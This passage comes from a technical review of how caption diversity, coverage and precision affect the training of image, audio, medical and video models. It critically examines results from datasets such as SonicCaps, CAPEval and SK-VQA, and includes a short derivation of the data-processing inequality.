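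Using several captioners is another way to avoid a single style. Aubin and colleagues tested this before choosing the captioners for MONET. They had BLIP-2, CogVLM2, Florence-2 and ShareGPT4V each caption the images of ImageNet, then trained one image generator on each set of captions and a fifth on a uniform mixture of all four. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better:

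| Captions | FID |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 7.5 |
| CogVLM2 | 7.3 |
| Florence-2 | 7.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 5.2 |
| Mixture of all four | 8.0 |

The mixture came last, behind the four separate models, which averaged 6.8. The difference is probably not due to chance, since another run that apparently used the same recipe scored 8.1.

Aubin and colleagues nevertheless chose a mixture for MONET, because the mixed model's images matched their prompts better according to LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. They take this as a sign of robustness to different prompts. But the test favours the mixture, because the test prompts came in equal parts from the same four captioners. The mixed model had trained on all four styles, while each of the other models had trained on only one. The result does show that a generator trained on one captioner does worse with the styles of the others. Testing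 whether the mixture also prepares a model for unseen styles would require prompts from a fifth captioner or from real users.

Training on ShareGPT4V's long captions alone gave by far the best FID. Aubin and colleagues attribute this to faster learning from verbose captions, and warn that a model trained this way does worse on unfamiliar prompts. A mixture contains only a quarter as many of those captions, so part of its poor FID may be due to the other captioners rather than to variety itself.

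### Coverage and precision

If captioners differ this much, it would help to know which of their properties matter. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, compared ten captioners from four model families. Annotators wrote long descriptions of 300 images and broke them down into 14,965 facts, about 50 per image. One fact about a picture of an amusement park is that its roller coaster track is purple. A language model then read each captioner's description, without the image, and marked every fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned. If the counts are *N*₊, *N*₋ and *N*₀, the two scores are

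$$C=100\,\frac{N_+ + N_-}{N_+ + N_- + N_0}\qquad P=100\,\frac{N_+}{N_+ + N_-}$$

*C* is coverage and *P* is precision. A caption that mentions 30 of 50 facts and gets 24 of those 30 right has a coverage of 60 and a precision of 80. Errors count towards coverage, so wrongly calling the track red raises *C* and lowers *P*.

Liu and colleagues then trained four models on each captioner's output, with the same images and settings every time. Two were multimodal language models, which learned from captions of 1.2 million images and then from a fixed set of instructions. The other two were image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, which learned from 50,000 and 100,000 images. For each of the four, they fitted a linear regression of the benchmark score on *C* and *P*:

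| Trained model | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with Qwen3-4B | +0.118 (*p* = 0.026) | not significant (*p* = 0.274) |
| CLIP with Vicuna-7B | +0.215 (*p* = 0.047) | not significant (*p* = 0.445) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | not significant (*p* = 0.322) | +0.189 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen-Image | not significant (*p* = 0.171) | +0.235 (*p* < 0.001) |

Ten more points of coverage are thus associated with about one or two more points in understanding, and ten more points of precision with about two more points in generation. This is plausible, since a multimodal language model may later be asked about anything in an image, and one wrong caption among a million does it limited harm, while wrong captions lead a generator directly to produce wrong images.

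The result for generators is the more solid one. It holds even without two captioners from the LLaVA-OneVision family that are far behind the others in both precision and generation. Among the remaining eight, precision has a correlation of 0.95 with the average generation score, compared with 0.86 for coverage.

The evidence on understanding is weaker. Ten captioners is a small sample for a regression with two predictors, especially when the predictors have a correlation of 0.81. Much of the effect could also come from differences between model families, because the Qwen3-VL and GLM captioners have both high coverage and high scores. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 32B captioner covers the most facts (68.5, against 60.2 for the 4B one) but produces the lowest average score for understanding (60.2 against 60.8). On tests of whether a model invents things that aren't in the image, neither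 coverage nor precision was a significant predictor, although Liu and colleagues read the results as favouring precision (*p* = 0.124).

Captioner size is a poor guide to coverage or precision. InternVL3.5-1B had higher coverage than the 8B version and gave better results for understanding. The 4B version had higher precision than the 8B version and gave better results for generation. Adding a larger captioner to a mixture may therefore help less than expected.

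The regressions have no term for length or diversity. Captions that cover more facts are usually longer, so coverage may partly be a proxy for length. Liu and colleagues also scored each caption separately. If five captions of one image each mentioned a different fifth of the facts, each would have a coverage of 20, although their combined coverage would be 100. Scoring an image's captions together would show whether role prompts add facts or only change the wording.

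## Many captions for each sound in SonicCaps

A recording can fit even more descriptions than a photograph can. The sound of pouring might come from hot coffee or lemon juice, and a listener often can't tell which. Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026) therefore collected many captions for each sound in *SONICCAPS*, about 15 million for roughly 700,000 clips. They trained contrastive models on the same clips with one, two or many captions each.

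The clips come from FreeSound, where anyone can upload recordings, from the BBC's sound effects archive, and from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. FreeSound's uploaders had already described their recordings, and paid annotators had captioned about 49,000 of the AudioSet clips for a dataset called AudioCaps. The BBC clips and the other AudioSet clips had captions from WavCaps, a dataset for which ChatGPT rewrote existing descriptions of about 400,000 clips without access to the audio.

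Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal language model that accepts audio, wrote the new captions. Lahrichi and colleagues gave the model up to ten seconds of each clip and the old caption, because it sometimes described things that weren't in the clip when given only the sound.

### Four prompts

Qwen3-Omni wrote about 24 captions per clip in response to four prompts. The first prompt produces the main caption, a factual sentence of 2 to 20 words. Much of this prompt is a list of things to avoid, which Lahrichi and colleagues refined on batches of about 50 clips. The list bans starting with "A", "An" or "The", mentioning "the audio" and using "is heard". It also bans names, places, dates and recording devices. Banning stock phrases should make the captions more varied, but banning names removes the kind of detail that made alt text valuable in the image experiments.

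The other three prompts include the main caption along with the sound. One asks for ten rephrased captions, another for ten captions of only a few words, similar to search queries, and the last for up to three nouns as tags. Qwen3-Omni writes each set of ten captions in a single response, so each caption can depend on the ones before it.

One FreeSound clip is a recording of pages being turned in a Dutch Bible that a church gave to the uploader's father in 1942. WavCaps reduces the description to "Pages of a book are being turned." The main caption in SonicCaps is "Turning pages of a book with crisp paper sounds in a quiet environment." The rephrased captions include "Reading in silence with audible page flips" and "A book being read aloud, with crisp page turns", which contradict each other. Another suggests that someone is looking through a photo album.

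The prompt may encourage such guesses. It presents its examples as different ways to express "dog barking", but one adds a screaming person and another adds bees and a train, so the examples differ in the events they describe as well as in their wording.

### Repetition in human and synthetic captions

Lahrichi and colleagues compared the main captions with the older texts for the same clips:

| Clips | Captions | Unique captions | Uses of the commonest caption | Mean length in words |
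|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, 49,000 | Annotators | 91.7% | 80 | 8.7 |
| AudioCaps, 49,000 | SonicCaps | 97.6% | 35 | 11.2 |
| FreeSound, 515,000 | Uploaders | 46.7% | 36,773 | 10.4 |
| FreeSound, 250,000 | WavCaps | 80.4% | 442 | 6.7 |
| FreeSound, 515,000 | SonicCaps | 92.4% | 317 | 11.1 |

On the AudioCaps clips, synthetic captions repeat each other less often than annotator captions. The most common annotator caption is "A man speaking." and the most common synthetic caption is "A man speaks while typing on a keyboard."

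Part of the difference probably comes from length, since longer sentences are less likely to match word for word. In SonicCaps, 92.4% of the main captions are unique, compared with 52.2% of the short ones, which average 4.5 words. The short captions contain more distinct words overall (47,000 versus 26,000), but they also have about four times as much text.

The model also had an advantage, because its prompt apparently contained the annotator's caption. It could keep whatever was distinctive there and add more. *AudioSetCaps* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotators had help too, since they could consult the video and AudioSet's labels for the clip.

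Near-duplicates also count as unique captions, and Lahrichi and colleagues don't report how much the captions differ in meaning or how many phrases they share. Their figures therefore show that the model copies whole captions less often, but not that it describes a wider range of things.

The uploaders' descriptions are far more repetitive, because people often upload a whole collection of sounds under one description. The most common one is a sentence about a single note from an analog synthesizer. Lahrichi and colleagues trained with batches of 448 clips, and a random batch of that size from FreeSound would include about 32 clips with that sentence. For each of those clips, the contrastive loss would count the other 31 copies as wrong answers.

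Some captions in SonicCaps are still repetitive, for example those for recordings of hi-hat cymbals that differ only slightly in texture. Lahrichi and colleagues think that Qwen3-Omni doesn't process sound finely enough to distinguish these recordings.

### Caption sampling perplexity

For training, Lahrichi and colleagues treat the old captions and the four kinds of new caption as five sources. Each time a clip comes up, they choose a source at random with a fixed probability and then choose one of its captions for that clip. If source *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and offers *N*ᵢ captions per clip, each of those captions has probability *p*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ. The caption sampling perplexity of *S* sources is

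$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{N_i}\right)$$

Like the Vendi score, this measure is an effective number, computed as the exponential of an entropy. Here it is the effective number of captions per clip, which is 1 if training always uses the same caption for a clip and 10 if it chooses among ten with equal probability.

The widest mixture draws on all five sources equally. They offer 1 old caption, 1 main caption, 10 rephrased captions, 10 short captions and 3 tags, so

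$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{2\log 5+2\log 50+\log 15}{5}\right)\approx 15.6$$

That is well below the total of 25 because the texts are not equally likely to be chosen. The main caption is chosen one time in five, and each rephrased caption one time in fifty.

Perplexity doesn't depend on the captions' content, so it would still be 15.6 if all ten rephrased captions were identical. Lahrichi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure semantic diversity.

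### From one caption to five sources

All the models in this experiment have the same architecture and train on the same clips. The baseline uses the old captions, which combine uploaders' descriptions from FreeSound, annotators' captions from AudioCaps and, for the remaining clips, WavCaps captions written by ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT wrote between a fifth and a quarter of the baseline text, the experiment compares one mixture of sources with others rather than human captions with synthetic ones.

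The table shows Recall@5 on AudioCaps and on 1,500 clips from three internal collections of sound effects. For audio-to-text search on AudioCaps, a search succeeds if it finds any one of the clip's five annotator captions. The perplexities are calculated with the formula above.

| Captions used in training | Perplexity | AudioCaps, text to audio | AudioCaps, audio to text | Sound effects, text to audio | Sound effects, audio to text |
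|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 1 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 23.6 | 26.6 |
| Main only | 1 | 71.1 | 67.6 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| 80% old, 20% main | 1.6 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| 20% old, 80% main | 1.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| 20% old, 40% main, 40% tags | 4.5 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 33.7 |
| 20% old, 40% main, 40% short | 7.2 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| 20% old, 40% main, 30% short, 10% tags | 8.0 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 31.1 | 34.6 |
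| 10% old, 30% main, 20% rephrased, 30% short, 10% tags | 15.9 | 78.9 | 71.6 | 31.1 | 35.3 |
| 20% from each source | 15.6 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 32.4 | 35.9 |

The AudioCaps test presumably has 380 clips, since every percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 380. The first two rows then differ by only two clips in text-to-audio search. Combining the old and main captions gains 16 clips over the old captions alone, and using all five sources gains another 14. With so few clips, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

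Adding a second caption brings roughly half of the improvement in text-to-audio search, although it raises the perplexity only from 1 to 1.6. The other half comes from increasing the perplexity nearly tenfold from 1.6. A second text from a different source therefore seems to help about as much as all the further captions together. Lai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined alt text with short synthetic captions of images.

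The ten rephrased captions add little. They first appear in the second-to-last row, where perplexity doubles from 8.0 to 15.9, but text-to-audio search improves by only five clips on AudioCaps and not at all on the sound effects. Short captions and tags seem to help more, which suggests that variety in length and format matters more here than more rewording. But Lahrichi and colleagues didn't train a model on rephrased captions without the short ones, so the rephrased captions might have helped more if they had been added before the short ones.

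In audio-to-text search on AudioCaps, a mixture of 80% old and 20% main captions gives the best result, and the widest mixture succeeds on seven fewer clips. That gap is too small to show that extra captions do harm, but it doesn't suggest that they help either. On a stricter version of the test, which requires all five annotator captions to be among the first ten results, the widest mixture succeeds for 19.5% of clips, compared with 11.8% for the 80–20 mixture. Perhaps training on many descriptions of one sound teaches the model to place all of them near that sound.

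The wide mixtures do better on the sound-effects test in both directions. This result is better evidence that the additional captions help, because the test has about four times as many clips and comes from outside the training collections.

### Listeners' ratings and caption quality

Lahrichi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from diversity and that better captions alone help little. To assess quality, they had 25 people listen to clips from a pool of 60, compare pairs of captions, and rate each caption from 1 to 5. The main captions scored higher than annotator captions, uploaders' descriptions, and WavCaps captions. About half of the main captions drew no complaint, compared with less than a quarter from each of the other sources.

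But listeners reported invented sounds much less often in annotator captions than in the synthetic ones. The main captions seem to have won because they were more detailed. The instructions explicitly told raters to favor texture, rhythm and background sounds, and the prompt for the main captions had also asked for background sounds.

Bai and colleagues asked only about accuracy, completeness and false information, and got a different ranking. On 79 clips, annotator captions averaged 3.79 out of 5, and both AudioSetCaps and WavCaps averaged 3.70. AudioSet's plain labels scored 3.81, slightly above every kind of caption. The differences are small, but they suggest that people prefer synthetic captions mainly when asked to reward vivid description.

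Switching from the old captions to the main ones is therefore a weak test of caption quality in general, because it adds detail but not necessarily accuracy. It also removes the annotator captions, whose style matches the AudioCaps test queries, so less familiar wording could offset a gain from better descriptions.

The listening test also casts doubt on a common way of filtering captions. Similarity scores from LAION-CLAP, an earlier contrastive model for sound, were almost unrelated to which captions listeners preferred (a rank correlation of −0.07). The correlation was 0.32 for the model trained on main captions, although training on captions in that style gave it an advantage. Bai and colleagues used LAION-CLAP to choose which AudioSetCaps captions to regenerate, so that step may have improved quality less than they hoped.

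### Zero-shot classification

Lahrichi and colleagues tested some of the same models on two sets of labelled sounds. ESC-50 has 50 classes, and its clips come from FreeSound, so they overlap with the training data. FoleyBench has 81 classes, and none of its clips overlap with that data.

| Model | ESC-50, first guess | ESC-50, first five | FoleyBench, first guess | FoleyBench, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
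| LAION-CLAP | 82.1% | 93.6% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Old captions only | 68.9% | 92.3% | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Main captions only | 65.6% | 89.9% | 9.7% | 24.8% |
| Five sources, unequal shares | 89.4% | 99.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% |
| Five sources, equal shares | 86.4% | 98.2% | 8.3% | 25.6% |

On ESC-50, accuracy rises by about 20 points with five sources. Tags and short captions closely resemble class names, which would make this test easier. The models had also probably trained on many of the test recordings, and with five sources each of those recordings came with many more texts.

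There is no comparable gain on FoleyBench. The model trained on a single main caption per clip is the most accurate on the first guess, and the equal mixture leads by less than a point when any of five guesses counts. The other five-source model leads on neither measure, though Lahrichi and colleagues describe both five-source models as the best on both benchmarks. LAION-CLAP scores 1.3%, about what random guessing would give, which is strange for a model that does so well on ESC-50.

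### Vocabulary in larger sound datasets

AudioSetCaps has 1.9 million synthetic captions. An audio-language model called Qwen-Audio-Chat first answers separate questions about the overall sound, any speech and any music. Mistral 7B, a language model without access to the sound, then turns the answers and AudioSet's labels into a caption. Bai and colleagues compare its vocabulary with those of several other datasets, including Clotho, another set of annotator captions, and LAION-Audio-630K, which contains many unedited web descriptions:

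| Dataset | Text | Captions | Mean length in words | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | Annotators | 30,000 | 11 | 4,000 |
| AudioCaps | Annotators | 57,000 | 9 | 5,000 |
| WavCaps | ChatGPT, from existing descriptions | 400,000 | 8 | 24,000 |
| AudioSetCaps | Models, from sound and labels | 1.9 million | 28 | 21,000 |
| LAION-Audio-630K | Web text, partly synthetic | 630,000 | 7 | 311,000 |

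AudioSetCaps has four times the vocabulary of AudioCaps, but in about a hundred times as much text, so the larger vocabulary is not evidence that its captions are more varied. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MECAT*, similarly compare their 22,595 different words with the 5,581 in AudioCaps, but their synthetic test set has 18 captions for each of about 20,000 clips, while the AudioCaps test set has about 1,000 clips.

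WavCaps has slightly more distinct words than AudioSetCaps in about a sixteenth of the text, presumably because ChatGPT kept many words from the original descriptions. LAION-Audio-630K has by far the largest vocabulary, though some of it must be noise. Uploaders' text can therefore repeat whole sentences thousands of times and still contain many words that captioners rarely use.

Combining datasets widens the range of subjects more than it varies the phrasing. In *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation*, Tseng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled eight collections into 10.7 million captions with 56,586 different words. The collections covered different aspects of sound, such as events, music and speaking style, but distinct-n was still lower than for captions of web images. Tseng and colleagues suspect that repetitive wording is one reason recognition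 of emotions and instruments improved relatively little with more data.

### Varied and repetitive captioners

Captioners differ considerably even when they write the same amount of text. In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) compared six captioners for a dataset of 366 million clips, testing one of them both with and without a reasoning step before the caption. They counted the distinct words in 80,000 tokens of short captions and 400,000 tokens of long ones. Two people ranked the captions of 50 clips from 1 (best) to 7.

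| Captioner | Different words, short captions | Different words, long captions | Mean human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio, with reasoning | 5,488 | 16,613 | 2.91 |
| MOSS-Audio, without reasoning | 5,054 | 15,768 | 3.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4,652 | 8,660 | 4.10 |
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 4,743 | 9,858 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2,693 | 6,619 | 4.32 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 2,284 | 7,078 | 4.57 |
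| Audex | 5,395 | 9,697 | 4.60 |

Qwen3-Omni, which wrote all of SonicCaps, is one of the two most repetitive captioners here. The prompts in SonicCaps may have partly offset this repetition, but a more varied captioner might have produced a better dataset from the same clips. The ranking may not hold for other tasks, since Qwen3-Omni was among the most varied by Distinct-2 in the speaking-style captions that Chandra and colleagues collected.

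A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee good captions. MOSS-Audio has the largest vocabulary and human judges rank it best, but they rank Audex last even though its short captions contain nearly as many different words.

Wijngaard and colleagues chose MOSS-Audio with reasoning for its quality and variety, and Qwen3-Omni for its speed. Each model captioned half of the clips that lacked text. The combined captions contain about 4,395 different words in the short sample and 11,976 in the long one. That is far more different words than Qwen3-Omni produces alone but fewer than MOSS-Audio does, so using both models increased variety only compared with using Qwen3-Omni alone.

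They also trained models on short captions, long captions or an equal mixture, which averaged 38.6, 38.5 and 39.1 over 30 audio tasks. They regard these differences as normal variation between runs. Adding short captions helped in SonicCaps, but here a second caption for the same clip had hardly any chance to make a difference. The models trained on only 128 million examples from a pool of 500 million clips, so most clips were never used and few can have been used twice.

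## More varied wording without new information in ultrasound captions

The rephrased captions in SonicCaps added little, but Qwen3-Omni was given the audio for each caption it wrote, so some may have contained new details. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested captions reworded by a language model that had no access to the scans.

Lyu and colleagues collected 16,464 ultrasound images of the breast, lung, thyroid and liver from six public datasets. Three datasets came with expert reports or annotations, which supply the text for 78% of the images. The other 3,599 images had only diagnostic labels or other metadata, so they built captions for these from templates such as "An ultrasound image of {Tissue} with {Condition} findings." For images with more metadata, the templates also include the patient's age and sex, the view and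 the findings.

Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then wrote three new captions for each of these images. Its prompt asked for natural clinical language, varied sentence structure and every available field, with the instruction "Never invent values, measurements, or findings." Lyu and colleagues kept one of the three at random. They measured diversity over 5,114 captions, which include 1,515 for two test sets:

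| Measure | Template captions | Reworded captions |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 64,762 | 98,243 |
| Mean length in words | 12.7 | 19.2 |
| Different words | 302 | 729 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.0047 | 0.0074 |
| Different word pairs | 964 | 4,525 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.0162 | 0.0486 |

Distinct-n usually falls as text gets longer, so its increase here reflects more varied wording. The captions were still very repetitive, since each distinct word pair occurred about 21 times on average, down from 62. Each image still had only one caption, so the rewording raised corpus diversity but not within-item diversity.

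### Accuracy on new scans

Lyu and colleagues trained contrastive models with an image encoder pretrained on about 4.5 million ultrasound images. The text encoder was either CLIP's or BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on clinical notes. They trained the small layers connecting the two encoders in every version, and also trained one or both encoders in some versions.

The models then classified breast scans from the BUSI dataset and liver scans from the AULI dataset as normal, benign or malignant. No model had trained on either dataset. These are the zero-shot accuracies with template captions and CLIP's text encoder, along with those of two existing models for comparison. One of the two, BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million biomedical image-text pairs.

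| Model | BUSI (breast) | AULI (liver) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 44.4% | 30.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Connecting layers trained | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Best version with one encoder also trained | 70.9% | 62.6% |
| Both encoders also trained | 18.8% | 27.2% |

Reworded captions gave no consistent gain, and they lowered accuracy in the stronger versions with CLIP's text encoder. Lyu and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

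The experiment is better evidence that rewording has no large benefit than that it does harm. Rewording changed only 22% of the captions, and Lyu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for this comparison, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Lyu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Qwen3-4B couldn't add clinical observations without seeing the scans. The second is that the template captions share more vocabulary with the short test prompts than the reworded captions do. The first would explain why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell. The second could explain a fall, although accuracy hardly changed when they used ten test prompts per class instead of one. That is a weak check, because all ten prompts were also templates. Testing with reworded prompts would be more informative.

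The contrastive loss may also have contributed. For 2,289 of the thyroid images, the only metadata were the organ and one of three conditions. A training batch of 32 pairs would include four or five of these images on average, so at least two captions would usually mean the same thing. The loss still treats each as a mismatch for the other's image. When the captions are worded more distinctively, the model can memorise which one goes with which image, which could lower the training loss without teaching it anything about thyroids.

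### The data-processing inequality

Lyu and colleagues' point about new observations is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the inequality to synthetic training data in general.

Let *X* be a scan, *M* its metadata and *T* a caption written only from the metadata. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*T*) is the average amount, in bits, by which reading the caption reduces one's uncertainty about the scan. The inequality is

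$$I(X;T)\le I(X;M)$$

To prove it, one can split the information that the metadata and the caption jointly give about the scan in two ways:

$$I(X;M)+I(X;T\mid M)=I(X;T)+I(X;M\mid T)$$

The term *I*(*X*;*T* | *M*) is the information the caption adds about the scan once the metadata is known. It is zero because the caption depends on the scan only through the metadata. The term *I*(*X*;*M* | *T*) can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*T*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*M*). Random sampling doesn't change this, because the random choices don't depend on the scan.

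Suppose the three thyroid conditions are equally common and the scan fully determines the condition. The label then gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the scan. A caption that names the condition keeps all 1.58 bits. If a rewrite calls both benign and malignant nodules "a lesion", only 0.92 bits remain. A thousand paraphrases of the label together still give at most 1.58 bits about the scan.

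### What a model can still learn from rewording

The inequality limits what a caption can reveal about its own scan, but the caption could still teach a model something general, such as what malignant nodules tend to look like. A language model may have learned this in training, even if it isn't in the metadata.

In Li, Sun and Deng's analysis, *X* can stand for the whole task instead of a single scan. Knowledge from outside the dataset is then an additional signal *S*, and the limit on what a model can learn rises to

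$$I(X;M)+I(X;S\mid M)$$

A fixed teacher model can supply such a signal, and so can a filter that rejects bad captions.

*A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (2023) added knowledge from clinical literature to captions. Most of its 288,307 retinal images had only labels. One model learned from plain captions of the form "A fundus photograph of [disease]" (the fundus is the back of the eye). Another also learned from descriptions of typical signs, such as "small white or yellowish-white deposits with sharp margins" for exudates, a kind of lesion. These descriptions add no information about an individual image beyond its label, but they can teach a model which signs different diseases share.

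On diseases absent from training, the descriptions raised average accuracy from 40.0% to 51.0% when the test prompts were disease names, and from 44.4% to 68.3% when they were descriptions of the signs. Some of the gain could come from having several texts per disease, which a control with paraphrased labels would have tested. The ultrasound experiment provides little evidence about the value of medical knowledge, because Qwen3-4B was instructed not to add typical signs to the captions.

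Knowledge from a language model may also be less useful than it seems. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) reports that when CLIP was tested without class names, a language model's descriptions of the classes did about as well as descriptions assigned to classes at random. The randomly assigned descriptions did better on two datasets. These descriptions were used for testing, so they might still be useful in training.

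Rewording can also help a model recognise the same meaning in different words. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from a paraphrase, but a text encoder has to learn that the two sentences mean the same thing. This may partly explain why language rewrites improved CLIP for Fan and colleagues.

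Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, train CLIP to give a COCO caption and its paraphrase similar embeddings. They also train the text encoder so that a separate language model can reconstruct an alternative caption from the embedding. Their model averaged 64.1% accuracy on five tests of whether a model can distinguish captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The best earlier method averaged 62.4%, and the original CLIP averaged 52.0%.

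The paraphrases don't explain all of the improvement, since the reconstruction task and deliberately difficult wrong captions also contributed. But this model was trained on two versions of a caption and learned that they belong together. The ultrasound models were trained on only one caption per scan, so they had much less opportunity to learn which wordings are equivalent.

### Five paraphrases for each film clip

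In *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Pegia, Stefanopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave models several wordings for each item. They used LSMDC, a dataset of film clips that each have one description, written by professionals for visually impaired audiences. Llama-3-8B wrote five paraphrases for each clip without seeing it. Pegia and colleagues then trained three retrieval models with and without the paraphrases, and tested them on 1,000 clips:

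| Model | Recall@1, original | Recall@1, with paraphrases | Recall@10, original | Recall@10, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCL | 16.4 | 18.8 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| TempMe | 17.8 | 20.7 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| X-CLIP | 16.9 | 19.0 | 33.6 | 34.3 |

All three models improved slightly, including on Recall@50. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Pegia and colleagues write that generated descriptions don't consistently improve retrieval.

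These gains don't contradict the data-processing inequality. The paraphrases could have made the models more robust to wording, and filtering them also added some visual information. Pegia and colleagues used CLIP to compare each paraphrase with frames from the clip and discarded paraphrases that fit poorly. Each decision to keep or discard a paraphrase adds at most one bit of information about the clip, but it can remove details that Llama guessed wrongly. Training on unfiltered paraphrases would show how much the filter mattered.

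Pegia and colleagues' results don't clearly show that captions by different people who had watched the video help far more than paraphrases, which we would expect if new information were much more valuable than new wording. On MSR-VTT, which has 20 annotator captions per video, using only one lowered Recall@1 by 1.4 to 3.9 points. On MSVD, which has about 40 per video, using only one lowered Recall@1 for two models and raised it for the third. These datasets differ too much from LSMDC for a direct comparison, but the additional annotator captions may have repeated much of the same content.

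### Facts that captions leave out

Even people who can see an image may leave out what a model needs to learn. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) study reporting bias, the tendency to omit what seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. For instance, few people would write that a picture of a dog and a cat contains no parrots.

Kamath and colleagues searched training data for keywords about position, number, negation and time. They then checked samples by hand, because a phrase such as "jeans under $25" says nothing about position. These are their estimates of the percentage of texts that really contain each kind of fact:

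| Training data | Main kind of text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Alt text | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | Annotator captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Synthetic text and academic datasets | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | Annotator captions and academic datasets | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Synthetic text has the same gaps, and it adds errors. In LLaVA-1.5's data, 12.4% of texts contain a number word, but only about half of those use it to count something visible. Many of the others give a wrong count, and some descriptions confuse left and right.

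Speakers of different languages mention different things in captions, but Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out information about negation, position, time and number. They tested a CLIP model whose training data included web captions translated into English. It scored higher than an English-only model on negation (15.5% against 11.5%), but lower on position (27.4% against 30.6%), time (51.5% against 58.5%) and number (23.3% against 43.4%).

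That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't count such facts in the translated captions. Both models also scored close to chance on position and time, and below chance on negation because CLIP tends to ignore the word "not". The counting test may have favoured the English-only model, because the test images came from LAION, the dataset that model was trained on.

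Asking people for the missing facts worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had online workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions, including their own, which requested all four kinds of fact. The table gives the number of captions, out of 100, that contained each kind:

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
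| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (part of Molmo's data) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

COCO's instructions tell workers not to describe the past or future, so its low score for time is expected. But captions written under the LLaVA and PixMo instructions, which cover counts and positions, also contained almost no statements about time. Even when workers had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, none of the 50 captions contained negation or a statement about time, though they mentioned position and number about twice as often. A photograph can't show what happens next, so statements about time must rely partly on the worker's general knowledge.

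Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a large training set with their instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The model's accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to only 50.7%. The 3.7-point gap between the two results amounts to about 19 of the 507 test images. Most of the counting examples came from TallyQA, a dataset of counting questions, so captions that mention more numbers might not help as much.

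## Questions written by models and by people

Questions can cover the counts and positions that captions tend to leave out, and they can vary in subject and difficulty as well as in wording. In *SK-VQA*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two million questions about images and found them far more varied than earlier sets of similar size. But most of those earlier questions came from templates, so we can't infer from this result how GPT-4's questions compare in variety with people's.

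### Two million questions from one prompt

The questions in SK-VQA are for training multimodal language models to answer using a passage of text. One image shows a hotel, and the questions are about when it opened, who owns it and what event it hosts every year. The photograph doesn't show any of this, so the model has to find the answers in the passage.

GPT-4 wrote the article and the questions in a single response. The prompt asked for a Wikipedia article related to the image, followed by question-answer pairs that met eight conditions. Each question had to refer to the image without naming the object in it, so that a reader would need both the image and the article. Each answer had to be a word or phrase from the article and could not be an object in the image. GPT-4 wrote about seven questions per article. Most of the images came from the web or Wikipedia, and about a tenth of the questions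 are about computer-generated images. For some Wikipedia images, GPT-4 received a real article and wrote only the questions.

Two filters produced smaller versions of the dataset. The first removes passages that contain the word "picture", "photo", "image" or "painting", since these are often just long captions. It leaves 1.53 million questions. The second also requires the answer to appear in the passage, which leaves 985,000. Neither filter checks whether the passage is true.

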